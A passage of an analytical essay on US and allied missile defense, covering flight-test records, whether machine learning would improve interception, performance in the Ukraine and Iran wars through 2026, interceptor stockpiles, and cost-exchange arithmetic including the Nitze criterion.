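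The second reply is the stronger one, and many weapons programs work this way. However, the evidence must then come from models, and DOT&E found gaps there too. The Pentagon has no independently accredited model for Patriot and has not validated its models of post-intercept debris. The agency stopped funding a digital simulation of the whole missile defense system in fiscal 2024, and DOT&E wrote that it could not fully assess the system's effectiveness without one. DOT&E also lacks access to the Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine.

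These gaps are partly due to limited funding. A 2015 test of THAAD and Aegis near Wake Island cost about $230 million, according to Roll Call's *US Military Finishes Layered Missile Defense System Test* (2015). In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan did not provide enough resources for future flights. The agency has since received money to replace an important test ship.

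### A failure, a success and a simulated shot

In January 2010, GMD missed its target because of problems with a newer kind of kill vehicle and with a sensor. The agency repeated the test that December, and everything worked until the last seconds, when a guidance error made the kill vehicle miss. Investigators traced the error to vibration from the kill vehicle's thrusters, which disturbed the instruments that measure its motion. The newer kill vehicle did not hit a target until June 2014.

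The agency had already put interceptors with the same kill vehicle in silos. If an attack had come in those years, all four interceptors fired at a warhead could have failed because of the same flaw, which the agency found only by flying the interceptor.

GMD's most important success came on May 30, 2017, when it first hit a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. The agency launched the target from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands and the interceptor from Vandenberg in California. Radars, including the floating X-band radar, sent tracking data to the fire control system, and the kill vehicle collided with the target in space. A week later, a Pentagon memo said GMD could defend the country against intermediate-range and intercontinental missiles that use basic countermeasures, according to ExecutiveGov.

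The test showed that the interceptor could hit a target moving at an intercontinental missile's speed, which earlier tests had not shown. GMD hit another such target in the 2019 salvo. In November 2020, an Aegis destroyer hit an intercontinental-range target with a newer SM-3 in a test Congress had required, according to Shephard Media's *MDA completes ‘first of a kind’ ICBM missile defence test*. Each of these tests involved a single attacking missile, so they give little information about how the systems would perform against a raid or against decoys built to deceive the kill vehicle.

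The evidence is thinner for maneuvering hypersonic targets. Off Hawaii on March 24, 2025, a C-17 transport aircraft dropped a medium-range missile carrying a hypersonic vehicle, according to Naval News' *Aegis Combat System Demonstrates System’s Capability to Counter Hypersonic Threats* (2025). The destroyer USS *Pinckney* detected and tracked the maneuvering vehicle, and the ship's combat system simulated an SM-6 engagement without firing an interceptor.

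A simulated engagement tests detection, tracking and fire control under real conditions, but it leaves out the last few seconds of homing, when weaving targets defeated many of Gaudet's simulated interceptors. The agency plans a live SM-6 test, called FTM-43, against the same kind of target, according to Overt Defense's *Aegis Combat System Performs Simulated Interception of Hypersonic Threat in New Test* (2025). DOT&E's review, published in 2026, still described a live intercept as a future test.

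Even so, Defence Industry Europe's *Missile Defense Agency certifies SM-6 Sea-Based Terminal system upgrade* reported that the agency has certified the SM-6 upgrade for use against hypersonic weapons. DOT&E judged from flight tests and simulation that the upgrade can engage "select" hypersonic threats in the terminal phase. That judgment is defensible, but it rests heavily on the simulation.

### The missing glide-phase interceptor

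Terminal defenses protect only the area around them. In April 2026, Marc Berkowitz, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for space policy, told senators that the US homeland has no defense against hypersonic weapons (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026).

The planned remedy is the Glide Phase Interceptor, a ship-launched missile meant to hit a glide vehicle earlier, while it is still maneuvering through the upper atmosphere. The United States is developing it with Japan and chose Northrop Grumman as the main contractor in 2024. The Missile Defense Agency delayed the first deliveries from 2032 to 2035 because of budget and technical problems, then moved them up to 2031 after Congress provided more money, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Says GPI To Deliver Four Years Faster After Previous Delays*.

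DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looks to demo hypersonic weapon interceptor in 2027* (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the agency's director, told lawmakers the new interceptor would "thin the herd" before terminal defenses fire. An early shot might also leave time for a second one, but only with a good track of the target while it is still beyond the ship's horizon. The interceptor therefore depends on satellites or aircraft as much as on its own performance.

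The Missile Defense Agency is preparing a demonstration called Project Maverick for fiscal year 2027. A glide vehicle will fly up the US East Coast while elevated sensors, probably on aircraft and satellites, track it. A battle management program will combine their data and direct a defending vehicle toward it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Defense Agency Plans Counter-Hypersonic Test in Fiscal 2027* reported that the budget documents don't specify whether the defender will try to hit the glide vehicle. A prototype of a cheaper interceptor, meant for mass production, is due for an intercept test in 2028.

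The Next Generation Interceptor, the replacement for GMD's current interceptors, will also arrive late, in 2030 rather than 2028, Collins told Congress in April 2026. The agency plans to fly two of the new interceptor's kill vehicles in an experiment in 2028 and launch the first two complete interceptors in 2029.

### Would AI have prevented the failures?

The listed causes of failure suggest that better steering or discrimination would have changed GMD's record only slightly. In three of its eight failures, the kill vehicle never separated from its booster. In two others, the interceptor never launched, once because of a badly configured software setting and once because a support arm in the silo did not retract. In another, the infrared sensor's cooling system malfunctioned. Only the two failures in 2010 occurred in the stage of flight that machine learning might improve, and vibration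 caused at least one of those. If AI had turned both into hits, GMD would have 14 successes in 20 tests instead of 12.

The Aegis failures are similar. Seven of the 11 in the 2021 record came from faulty parts, such as a rocket motor, a seeker and a switch. The agency was still investigating two others and attributed the remaining two to operator error. Software that checked operators' inputs might have prevented those last two, but it would not need machine learning.

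This evidence is biased, however, because the tests rarely included the conditions in which AI is supposed to help, such as convincing decoys, hard maneuvers and large raids. Tests against simple targets can reveal bad hardware but would not reveal a poor classifier. The record shows that reliable hardware accounts for much of the difference between an interceptor that hits 60 percent of the time and one that hits 90 percent, but it doesn't show that AI would add little in war.

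No public US test has measured a machine-learning component's effect separately. Collins told Congress that the agency is embedding AI "across the kill web" but did not name a flight test of it. DOT&E's review of fiscal 2025 does not mention machine learning. The Golden Dome program has not published a comparison of old and new software from its first large tests, which DefenseScoop reported on in August 2026.

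The closest thing to such a test was in June 2025, when the agency tried new object-classification software on an early-warning radar in Alaska. Collins called it "a huge success" and said the agency would extend it to all radars of that type. The testimony included no accuracy figures or indication of whether the software uses machine learning. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the flight, and GMD only simulated the intercept.

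Comparing intercept rates directly would take far too long. In Gaudet's baseline case, a conventional interceptor succeeds 70 percent of the time and a learned one 95 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the agency would need about 35 flights of each version, or 70 in all. At GMD's historical rate of 20 tests in 24 years, that would take more than 80 years. Collins has promised test opportunities at least every quarter. At one test per quarter, the comparison would still take more than 17 years, even if every test were an intercept attempt for this purpose.

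The agency could test trackers and classifiers much more cheaply by feeding the sensor data from one flight to both the old software and the new, letting only one of them control the engagement, and comparing their answers afterwards. Both versions would face identical objects, so differences between flights would not affect the comparison. A team separate from the developers would have to design the decoys and keep them secret until launch, and the agency would have to decide beforehand how to score warheads missed, decoys flagged, and seconds taken. DOT&E already recommends targets with adjustable features so that testers can explore many variations of a threat, and these targets would suit such a test well.

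Replaying recorded flight data works less well for testing steering. Two guidance programs would move the interceptor differently and so receive different sensor data, which means a recording from one flight cannot show what the other program would have done. Testers would have to compare the programs in simulation and use a smaller number of live flights to check that the simulation is accurate. Those live flights have not yet begun for maneuvering hypersonic targets.

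## How did missile defenses perform in the wars of 2022 to 2026?

Recent wars have included large raids, hard maneuvers and enemies who changed tactics after a failure, all of which are rare in flight tests. Ukraine has used American-made Patriot batteries against Russian ballistic missiles since 2023, and Israel and the United States defended against Iranian ones in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Published interception rates from these wars range from 6 percent to 92 percent. Some of that spread comes from differences in the missiles and defenses, but much of it depends on which missiles people chose to count.

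### Ukraine

Russia's main ballistic weapons against Ukraine are the truck-launched, short-range Iskander-M, the similar North Korean KN-23, and the air-launched Kinzhal. The Iskander usually flies lower than an ordinary ballistic missile and can change course.

Between September 2022 and October 24, 2025, Russia fired 939 Iskander and Kinzhal missiles, and Ukraine intercepted 227 of them, or 24 percent. These figures come from *Iskander*, an article by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, which analyzes strike data compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk.

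That month the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified its missiles to get past Patriot. The missiles now veer off course near their targets and dive steeply or turn sharply, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine’s Patriot Defenses* (2025). Forces News' *Patriot-proof* reported that the interception rate fell from 37 percent in August to 6 percent in September.

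The drop looks different over a longer period. The table uses RUSI's figures up to October 2025 and, after that, figures from a monthly monitor that the Kyiv Dialogue publishes with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation. The two sources may not count exactly the same missiles.

| Period | Fired | Intercepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, before the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
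| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| October 1 to 24, 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| December 2025 | 57 | not given | about 25% |
| March 2026 | 42 | not given | about 35% |

RUSI's 37 percent is an average for June through September. If the September rate was 6 percent, the rate from June to August must have been well above 37 percent. The interception rate fell that autumn, but from an unusually good summer to about the level of the spring. By March 2026 it was almost back to the summer average.

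The summer average is a poor guide to any single attack. Ukraine intercepted nothing in 36 of the 50 attacks, and 52 of its 67 interceptions came in six engagements. In one of them it stopped all eight missiles. If Ukraine had an independent 37 percent chance against each missile, it would stop eight out of eight less than once in 2,500 tries. The leakage formula's assumption of independence fails badly here, partly because Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries and many of the missiles were probably aimed at places that none of them covered. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal found that even in areas with Patriots the interception rate fell to 15 percent over 2024.

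They also point out that this unevenness can help a defender. Russia can keep attacking a Ukrainian target until a missile gets through. In a war with NATO, it would need to be sure of destroying some targets early, and it could not be sure against a defense that sometimes stops everything.

It is still unclear why the missiles became harder to stop. In May 2025, Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, blamed their maneuvers, which make it harder for Patriot's software to predict where they will be, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. Weaving targets posed the same problem in Gaudet's simulations. But Ukraine's best months came just after Ihnat's complaint, so maneuvering alone does not explain the timing.

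One of three explanations Cranny-Evans and Kaushal consider is that Russia may be firing the Iskander on a steeper path, which makes it arrive faster. At a given altitude, the force available for a turn grows with the square of speed, so a missile flying twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The steeper path shortens the missile's range, but recent Iskander targets have often been within 200 km of Russian-held territory. This explanation is weaker for the newer Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, which has hit test targets that flew much faster than an Iskander. The older type that Ukraine also uses may be less able to hit the faster missile.

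Another possibility is that Russia has improved the six decoys that an Iskander can release. That would fit reports of a software upgrade, though Cranny-Evans and Kaushal found no concrete evidence for it. They doubt that larger salvos are the cause, because Ukraine seems to do better when Russia fires more Iskanders at once.

### Israel and Iran, 2024 and 2025

Israel faced Iranian ballistic missiles under better conditions. When Iran fired 110 to 130 of them in April 2024, Israel was defending a small area against medium-range missiles that carried no countermeasures (Fetter and Wright 2025). The three targets Iran named were also far from densely populated areas.

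Iran fired about 200 more missiles on October 1, 2024. Roughly 180 reached Israeli airspace, and about 100 struck Israeli bases. Israel had evacuated people from several bases, assigned its long-range Arrow interceptors to its most important sites, especially radars, and let some missiles land elsewhere. A simple interception rate would count those missiles as failures even though Israel chose not to intercept them.

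Officials published little about the interceptors they fired that night. The US Navy disclosed only that it had fired a dozen and stopped "a handful" of missiles. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* takes "a handful" to mean four to six, a success rate of 33 to 50 percent. It also uses a video filmed in Jordan to estimate that Israel and the United States fired about 30 interceptors at missiles in space.

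The June 2025 war lasted 12 days. Cicurel (2025), in *Shielded by Fire*, gives a detailed account for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a think tank that has pressed for closer military cooperation between Israel and the United States. Iran launched 574 ballistic missiles, of which 532 threatened Israeli territory. Israel and the United States tried to intercept 322 and stopped 273, and 49 hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases. The same counts produce very different success rates:

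| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptions per missile the defenders shot at | 273 / 322 | 85% |
| Interceptions per missile that threatened Israel | 273 / 532 | 51% |
| Interceptions per missile launched | 273 / 574 | 48% |
| Launched missiles that hit nothing important | 525 / 574 | 91% |

Israel's Defense Ministry claimed to have intercepted 86 percent of the missiles Iran launched, according to FDD's *Israeli Assessment of Recent Conflict With Iran Reveals 86 Percent Success Rate* (2025). By Cicurel's count, that figure is about right for the missiles the defenders shot at but far too high as a share of all launches.

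The 85 percent figure has another weakness. Subtracting 273 interceptions from 322 attempts leaves 49 misses, exactly the number of damaging hits. That would mean every missile that got past an interceptor caused damage and every missile the defenders ignored landed harmlessly. It is more likely that someone calculated the number of attempts by adding interceptions to hits. An earlier JINSA count, described in CNN's *US Used About a Quarter of its High-End Missile Interceptors*, had only 201 interceptions and 57 hits, which gives 78 percent by the same method.

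According to the JINSA data in CNN's report, the share of Iran's missiles that penetrated the defenses rose from 8 percent in the first week of the war to 16 percent in the second half and 25 percent on the last day. Iran had switched from large night barrages to smaller, more frequent attacks, which exposed fewer launchers to Israeli aircraft. It also fired heavier and more accurate missiles and aimed more often at cities, where Israel could not let a missile land. The rise could therefore reflect better missiles, different targets or worn-down defenses, and the percentages alone are not enough to separate these causes.

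Attacking Iran's launchers also reduced the number of missiles that defenders had to intercept. Iran had planned to respond with 500 to 1,000 ballistic missiles. Israel's opening strikes delayed Iran's first large wave by 18 hours, and by the end of the war Iran had about 100 of its nearly 500 launchers left.

CNN's sources said the United States fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors, and possibly as many as 150, about a quarter of its supply. Cicurel estimates that it fired more than 150, plus about 80 SM-3s from ships, and that these made up about 70 percent of all interceptors used. That implies a total of roughly 330, about one for each missile the defenders shot at. Air defenders usually fire at least two interceptors at a ballistic missile, so the estimate for Israel's own use is probably too low. Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection* notes that there is little public data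 on interceptor use in that war.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the campaign ran for 39 days until a ceasefire on April 8. A further agreement in June soon collapsed (Korte, 2026), and fighting resumed in July. On July 17, Iranian missiles and drones killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. By August 7, the United States had paused its air campaign again.

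This time Iran fired at more than a dozen countries. In *The Eroding Shield*, Cicurel (2026) counts about 1,560 ballistic missiles, 3,770 drones and 28 cruise missiles in the first weeks. Iran fired more than 430 of the ballistic missiles on the first day but averaged fewer than 30 a day in the second week, mainly because American and Israeli aircraft were destroying its launchers. Israeli officials said Iran had about 300 launchers on March 3 and 160 on March 11.

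Cicurel credits the defenders with stopping over 90 percent of Iran's missiles and drones. Lappin reports in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* that the Israeli military claimed to have intercepted 92 percent of more than 400 missiles fired at Israel alone. The military later counted about 650 missiles fired at Israel (The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026)). Armstrong (2026), writing after four weeks of war, counted at least nine large warheads that had still got through.

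The overall rate also does not show a sharp change during March. In the first two weeks, 3 percent of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel hit populated areas, compared with about 27 percent between March 13 and 22. The later hits barely changed the average because Iran was launching far fewer missiles by then.

Cicurel attributes most of the increase to cluster warheads, which release 24 to 80 small bombs high above the target and scatter them over several miles. The Israeli military estimated that more than half of the missiles Iran fired in this war carried them, compared with three known uses in June 2025. An interceptor has to destroy such a missile before it re-enters the atmosphere, because a later hit may not stop the bombs. A defender can therefore record an interception and still suffer damage on the ground. Israel's longest-range interceptor, Arrow-3, works in space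 but is scarce.

Israel also began to ration interceptors. On March 19, its officials reportedly admitted that the military was saving them by not shooting at some of the small bombs, which were less dangerous than large warheads. People in shelters were generally safe from the small bombs, but these had killed nine of the 24 civilians who had died in Israel from Iranian missiles by then. Rationing deliberately lowers the interception rate, and Cicurel warns that Iran could see the lower rate as proof that its tactics worked.

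Rationing did not cause every leak. On March 21, Israeli defenses tried several times but failed to stop two missiles with large conventional warheads, which hit Dimona and Arad and injured nearly 200 people. A common-cause failure would produce repeated misses against the same missile, but bad luck could too.

Iran also attacked the sensors that guide the interceptors. Its strikes damaged radars and communications at seven American sites, including an early-warning radar in Qatar worth about $1.1 billion. Several of these attacks probably succeeded because radars that watch for high-flying missiles cannot reliably detect low-flying drones. With less accurate tracking, a battery may have to fire more interceptors at each missile or may miss altogether.

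About 5 percent of Iran's drones hit something, compared with about 6 percent of its ballistic missiles. Drones caused more than 180 hits, twice as many as ballistic missiles, mainly because Iran launched more than twice as many of them. Cicurel emphasizes the totals and concludes that drones evaded interception more often, which the hit rates don't support.

Claims from the warring governments need particular care. Lappin reported Israeli military figures showing that Israel had put well over 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile stockpile and launchers out of action. American intelligence later judged that Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles, according to the Washington Post's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel’s missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). The two claims are hard to reconcile, even though the Israeli figure includes launchers and Iran may have dug some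 missiles out of damaged sites.

### How many interceptors are left?

The Pentagon does not publish its interceptor stocks. The most widely used estimates come from *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 report by Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Cancian and Park add up past deliveries from budget documents, subtract 5 percent for training and testing, then subtract the interceptors used in earlier wars. To estimate how many were used in the Iran war, they combine figures from the Pentagon and Gulf governments with information on the forces in the region and past firing habits.

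CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* updated the numbers in July. About a week later, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published its own estimate, reported in The Maritime Executive's *U.S. No Longer Has Enough Interceptors to Deter China*.

| Estimate | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS in April: stock before the war | 2,330 | about 360 |
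| CSIS in April: used in 39 days | 1,060 to 1,430 | 190 to 290 |
| Left after 39 days, by subtraction | 900 to 1,270 | 70 to 170 |
| CSIS in July: stock before the war | more than 2,300 | 452 |
| CSIS in July: left | 759 to 827 | 234 to 278 |
| Heritage in August: left | about 1,500 | about 200 |

CSIS's Patriot estimates are consistent, with the stock down about 55 percent at the April ceasefire and about 65 percent by late July, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). An American official told ABC that the numbers roughly matched estimated use. Heritage's much higher figure shows how uncertain outside estimates are.

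CSIS's estimate of the remaining THAAD interceptors was higher in July than in April because CSIS had added 92 interceptors to its estimate of the prewar stock. In April, Cancian and Park assumed that the United States had received no THAAD interceptors since August 2023, since the budget documents scheduled none before April 2027. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* reported in May that newer documents showed deliveries had already resumed, apparently because the government had moved American orders ahead of allied ones. Those deliveries are the most likely source of the 92 added interceptors.

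They do not close the whole gap, because subtracting April's estimate of use from 452 leaves 162 to 262, somewhat less than the July range. Either more interceptors arrived during the war or CSIS lowered its estimate of how many the United States fired. New arrivals seem likely, because the Washington Post's sources said that American forces fired more than 200 THAADs defending Israel alone, and other THAAD batteries were defending the Gulf.

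Some later reports still use the older estimates. In August, Israel National News' *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the United States had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which matches the top of the April range. *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) reports that an October analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies also used the April figures. The July estimate, that the stock was down by about half, is based on better delivery data.

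American partners were also short of interceptors. Cicurel estimated in March that Bahrain had used 87 percent of its Patriot interceptors, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent each, Qatar about 40 percent and Saudi Arabia about 10 percent of its various interceptors. Israel conserved its best interceptors. It fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 medium-range David's Sling missiles, and a prewar agreement left American forces to intercept most of the ballistic missiles, the Washington Post's sources said.

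Shortages can raise leakage even if every interceptor works as well as before. CSIS warned in July that American forces might fire fewer interceptors at each incoming weapon. In the earlier leakage example, with a kill probability of 0.7, firing two interceptors instead of three raises leakage from 2.7 percent to 9 percent. *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (Finley, 2026) reports that Cancian expected only a small increase in leakage, which would fit a higher kill probability. At 0.9, the same change raises leakage from 0.1 percent to 1 percent.

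Stocks may also have affected decisions about the war. Cancian thought concern about munitions was probably one reason for the August pause, according to ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026). The Pentagon maintained throughout that it had everything it needed. CSIS agreed in April that the United States could continue this war under any plausible scenario, because Iran's fire had dropped steeply. It saw the danger in a later war with China, and expects Patriot and THAAD stocks to take three years or more to return to prewar levels.

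### Was machine learning responsible?

Automation played a part. According to Cicurel, Israel's Arrow system combined data from all the sensors in June 2025 and recommended which unit should fire at which missile, and in what order. US officials want AI to do much the same for Golden Dome. But Aegis and Patriot have made such recommendations from written rules for decades, and Cicurel's description does not make clear whether Arrow used learned software, written rules or both. Forces News says Patriot uses algorithms to adjust to particular weapons, but those algorithms could also be either kind.

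Interception rates could not show whether AI favors offense or defense, even if every battery had run learned software. Iran's hit rate against Israel rose from 3 to 27 percent within weeks, while Ukraine's interception rate rose from 16 to 37 percent and fell back to 18 within a year. Gaudet's best controller raised hits in simulation from 70 to 95 percent. A gain of that size would be hard to detect among such swings without a record of which software guided each shot.

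Cicurel attributes the 2026 results to years of regional coordination, the American buildup before the war, Iran's decision to disperse its fire, strikes on launchers, Israel's distance from Iran, and several layers of defense. Learned software in one of those layers may have helped, but the other causes are enough to explain why most of the missiles failed.

The attackers' most effective changes did not require machine learning either. Iran changed its warheads, fired smaller salvos and sent cheap drones against radars. Better software would help little against a cluster warhead that has already opened, or with a radar that no longer works, but it might let defenders use fewer interceptors. Defense One (2026) reported a Heritage estimate that American and allied forces fired about 1,738 interceptors at 565 ballistic and 57 cruise missiles in the first four days of the 2026 war, or about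 2.8 per missile.

The Heritage Foundation (2026) also calculated that revising the shot doctrine, the rule for how many interceptors to fire at each missile, would reduce the number of THAAD interceptors needed for a war in the Indo-Pacific by 44 percent and the number of the newest Patriot interceptors by 22 percent. Faster tracking and more reliable kill assessment would make such a rule safer by leaving time to fire, check whether the missile was destroyed, and fire again if needed. Striking targets on the Chinese mainland would reduce the need for both types by about half, but it would mean bombing a nuclear power.

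## Is it cheaper to add missiles or interceptors?

Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, costs about $3.9 million. At the Heritage Foundation's estimate of 2.8 interceptors per Iranian missile, defenders who fired only PAC-3 MSEs would have spent about $11 million to counter each missile, which may have cost Iran a few hundred thousand dollars.

The cost-exchange ratio turns this comparison into a fraction:

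(interceptors fired per missile × price of an interceptor) / price of the missile

The ratio hardly matters in a single engagement, because a crew under attack fires whatever it has. It matters over a long campaign or a rivalry of many years, when both sides keep buying. At a ratio of 5, the defender has to spend five times the attacker's missile budget to keep up. The United States could outspend Iran by that much, but probably not China. In a war of a few weeks, existing stocks matter more than prices. CSIS estimates that a new order of interceptors takes more than four years to arrive in full.

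### What each side pays

CSIS took its prices from 2026 budget documents, and Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026) lists them. The last column shows the money requested for 2027 divided by the number of interceptors, using the Pentagon's *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*.

| Interceptor | CSIS price | Average in 2027 request | Number requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | $4.4 million | 3,203 |
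| SM-6 | $5.3 million | not calculated | not calculated |
| THAAD | $15.5 million | $13.3 million | 857 |
| SM-3 | $28.7 million | $31.0 million (newest version) | 136 |
| | | $16.0 million (older version) | 78 |

The 2027 averages are rough because, for example, the PAC-3 money also pays for support and engineering. Congress also may not approve the orders. According to the Washington Times (2026), 86 percent of the interceptors in the Pentagon's request depend on a separate spending bill.

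Larger orders don't seem to lower prices much. The Pentagon wants about nine times as many PAC-3 MSEs in 2027 as in 2026, but the average price falls only from $4.6 million to $4.4 million.

The costs of the attacking missiles are much less certain. Danny Citrinowicz, an Israeli analyst, told Fox News that a ballistic missile may cost Iran a few hundred thousand dollars to build. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* notes some evidence that people underestimate the cost of the weapons Iran supplies to the Houthis in Yemen, so estimates for Iran's own missiles may also be low.

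Russia and China do not publish missile prices. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends about $1 million per target struck with its most cost-effective missile, possibly the Kh-22 cruise missile, but this is not the price of one missile. The US Army's Precision Strike Missile is a useful stand-in for Russia's Iskander, since both are short-range ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request works out to $1.7 million per Precision Strike Missile.

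*Defending Against Hypersonic Weapon Threats* (Lingel, 2025) estimates that hypersonic missiles in general cost tens of millions of dollars each. This is the nearest figure for Chinese hypersonic missiles, but it is based on American programs, and China may pay much less.

Firing two PAC-3 MSEs costs $7.8 million, which is 26 times the price of a $300,000 Iranian missile and 4.6 times the price of a $1.7 million one. Against a $20 million hypersonic missile, the two interceptors would cost 0.4 times as much as the missile, which favors the defender if they can hit it.

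### The Nitze criterion

In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave the best-known rule for using this ratio. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was then researching defenses against Soviet missiles. Nitze said that any such defense should be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that expanding it should cost so little that the other side has no incentive to add missiles.

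In May 1985, Reagan made it official policy that adding defenses must cost less than adding the missiles they would have to stop. The White House directive, *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), called this rule "much more than an economic argument". If an extra missile costs more than the extra defense needed to stop it, the rival has a reason to stop building missiles. In 1986 Nitze added that the defense had to be cheaper than the countermeasures needed to overcome it. This matters because decoys can cost much less than missiles.

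The rule compares the cost of the next interceptor with the cost of the next missile, after the defender has paid for radars and a command network. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger feared that opponents would count those fixed costs against the first deployments. A $1 billion radar adds $10 million to the cost of each interceptor if it supports 100 of them, but only $1 million if it supports 1,000. *SDI Briefing*, a memo by National Security Council staff members Tobey and Steiner, called the concern legitimate. The staff removed specific cost comparisons from policy guidance but kept the rule, because dropping it would have exposed SDI to the charge that it encouraged the Soviets to build more missiles.

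Leaving out fixed costs can also make defense look cheaper than it is. An attacker that fires from a new direction may force the defender to buy another radar, and stopping a larger raid may take more launchers as well as more interceptors.

*A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) raises the more basic objection that people apply the rule only to missile defense. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would cost far less, yet nobody rejects carriers for that reason alone. The point about consistency is fair, but the rule also exists to discourage a rival from building more nuclear missiles, and an extra ICBM threatens a city rather than a carrier.

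### One hundred warheads

Suppose an attacker fires 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the defender wants at least a 95 percent chance of stopping each warhead. If misses are independent, the defender needs the smallest *n* for which

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

At *p* = 0.6, three shots per missile let 6.4 percent through and four let 2.6 percent through, so the defender needs 400 interceptors. At *p* = 0.85, two shots let 2.25 percent through, so 200 interceptors are enough. Better guidance therefore halves the cost, from $1.56 billion to $780 million with PAC-3 MSEs.

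The number of interceptors needed falls in steps because a defender can't fire half an interceptor. Raising *p* from 0.85 to 0.94 doesn't reduce it under this standard, since one shot still falls short of 95 percent. The standard also allows two or three of the 100 warheads through on average. If the warheads were nuclear and the defender wanted a 95 percent chance of stopping all 100, it would need 900 interceptors at *p* = 0.6 and 400 at *p* = 0.85.

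Having time for a second round can save nearly as many interceptors as better accuracy. At *p* = 0.6, a defender who can fire two interceptors, check the result and fire two more if needed uses 232 on average instead of 400.

None of this meets Nitze's rule when the attacker's missiles are cheap. If the attacker's 100 missiles cost $1.7 million each, or $170 million in all, the defender spends 9.2 times as much at *p* = 0.6 and 4.6 times as much at *p* = 0.85. Even if a PAC-3 MSE never missed and the defender fired only one at each missile, it would cost 2.3 times as much as its target. With two shots per missile, an interceptor would have to cost less than $850,000 to meet the rule.

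If the attacker adds 100 decoys that the defender cannot tell from warheads, the defender has 200 objects to shoot at and, at *p* = 0.85, again needs 400 interceptors. At an illustrative $100,000 per decoy, the attacker spends $10 million to cancel the defender's saving of $780 million.

Patriot intercepts missiles in the atmosphere, so an attacker would need decoys heavier than balloons. Balloons would be enough against SM-3s, which work in space, and the 400 interceptors would cost $11.5 billion instead of $5.7 billion. A classifier that recognized the decoys would therefore be worth as much to the defender as the whole improvement in guidance.

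Common-cause failures, which make every interceptor fired at a warhead miss, limit how much a defender gains by buying more interceptors. Suppose each warhead has a 10 percent chance of causing such a failure, and a single interceptor still hits 85 percent of the time overall. Two shots then let through 10.3 percent of warheads, compared with 2.25 percent if misses were independent, and twenty shots would still let through 10 percent. If the single-shot hit rate is *p* = 0.6 instead, four shots let through about 11 percent. In both cases, the defender can't stop 95 percent of warheads, however many interceptors it buys.

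The same average can also result from separate failures or simultaneous ones. If each warhead has an independent chance of being tracked wrongly, about ten out of 100 get through in a typical raid. If the fault is in software that every battery shares, the defense stops nearly all the warheads in nine raids out of ten and none in the tenth.

A second type of interceptor can reduce leakage when more of the same type cannot. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, one from each of two systems that share no sensors, software or training data. If each interceptor hits 85 percent of the time and their failures are independent, leakage returns to 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent, with the same 200 interceptors. But the defender has to pay for a second development program and a second set of radars.

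### Is the interceptor's price the right comparison?

Peter Mitchell, a US Army air defense officer, argues in the Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* that an interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. A PAC-3 MSE costs very little compared with a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew.

A crew should decide whether to fire by comparing the interceptor's price with the damage it would be expected to prevent. If each interceptor has a hit probability of *p* = 0.85, a second one matters only if the first misses and the second hits, which happens about 13 percent of the time. At $3.9 million, the second interceptor is worth firing if the warhead would otherwise do more than about $31 million in damage. Many military targets and almost any inhabited building would meet that threshold.

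The argument is less useful to a government deciding what to buy, because an attacker can keep adding missiles and there may be cheaper ways to prevent the same damage. Lingel suggests moving valuable equipment often, hardening buildings and setting out decoys. CSIS also justifies expensive interceptions in the Red Sea by the value of what they protect, but it concedes that the United States can't afford to intercept Houthi missiles indefinitely. It sees air defense as a way to gain time to end the threat by other means.

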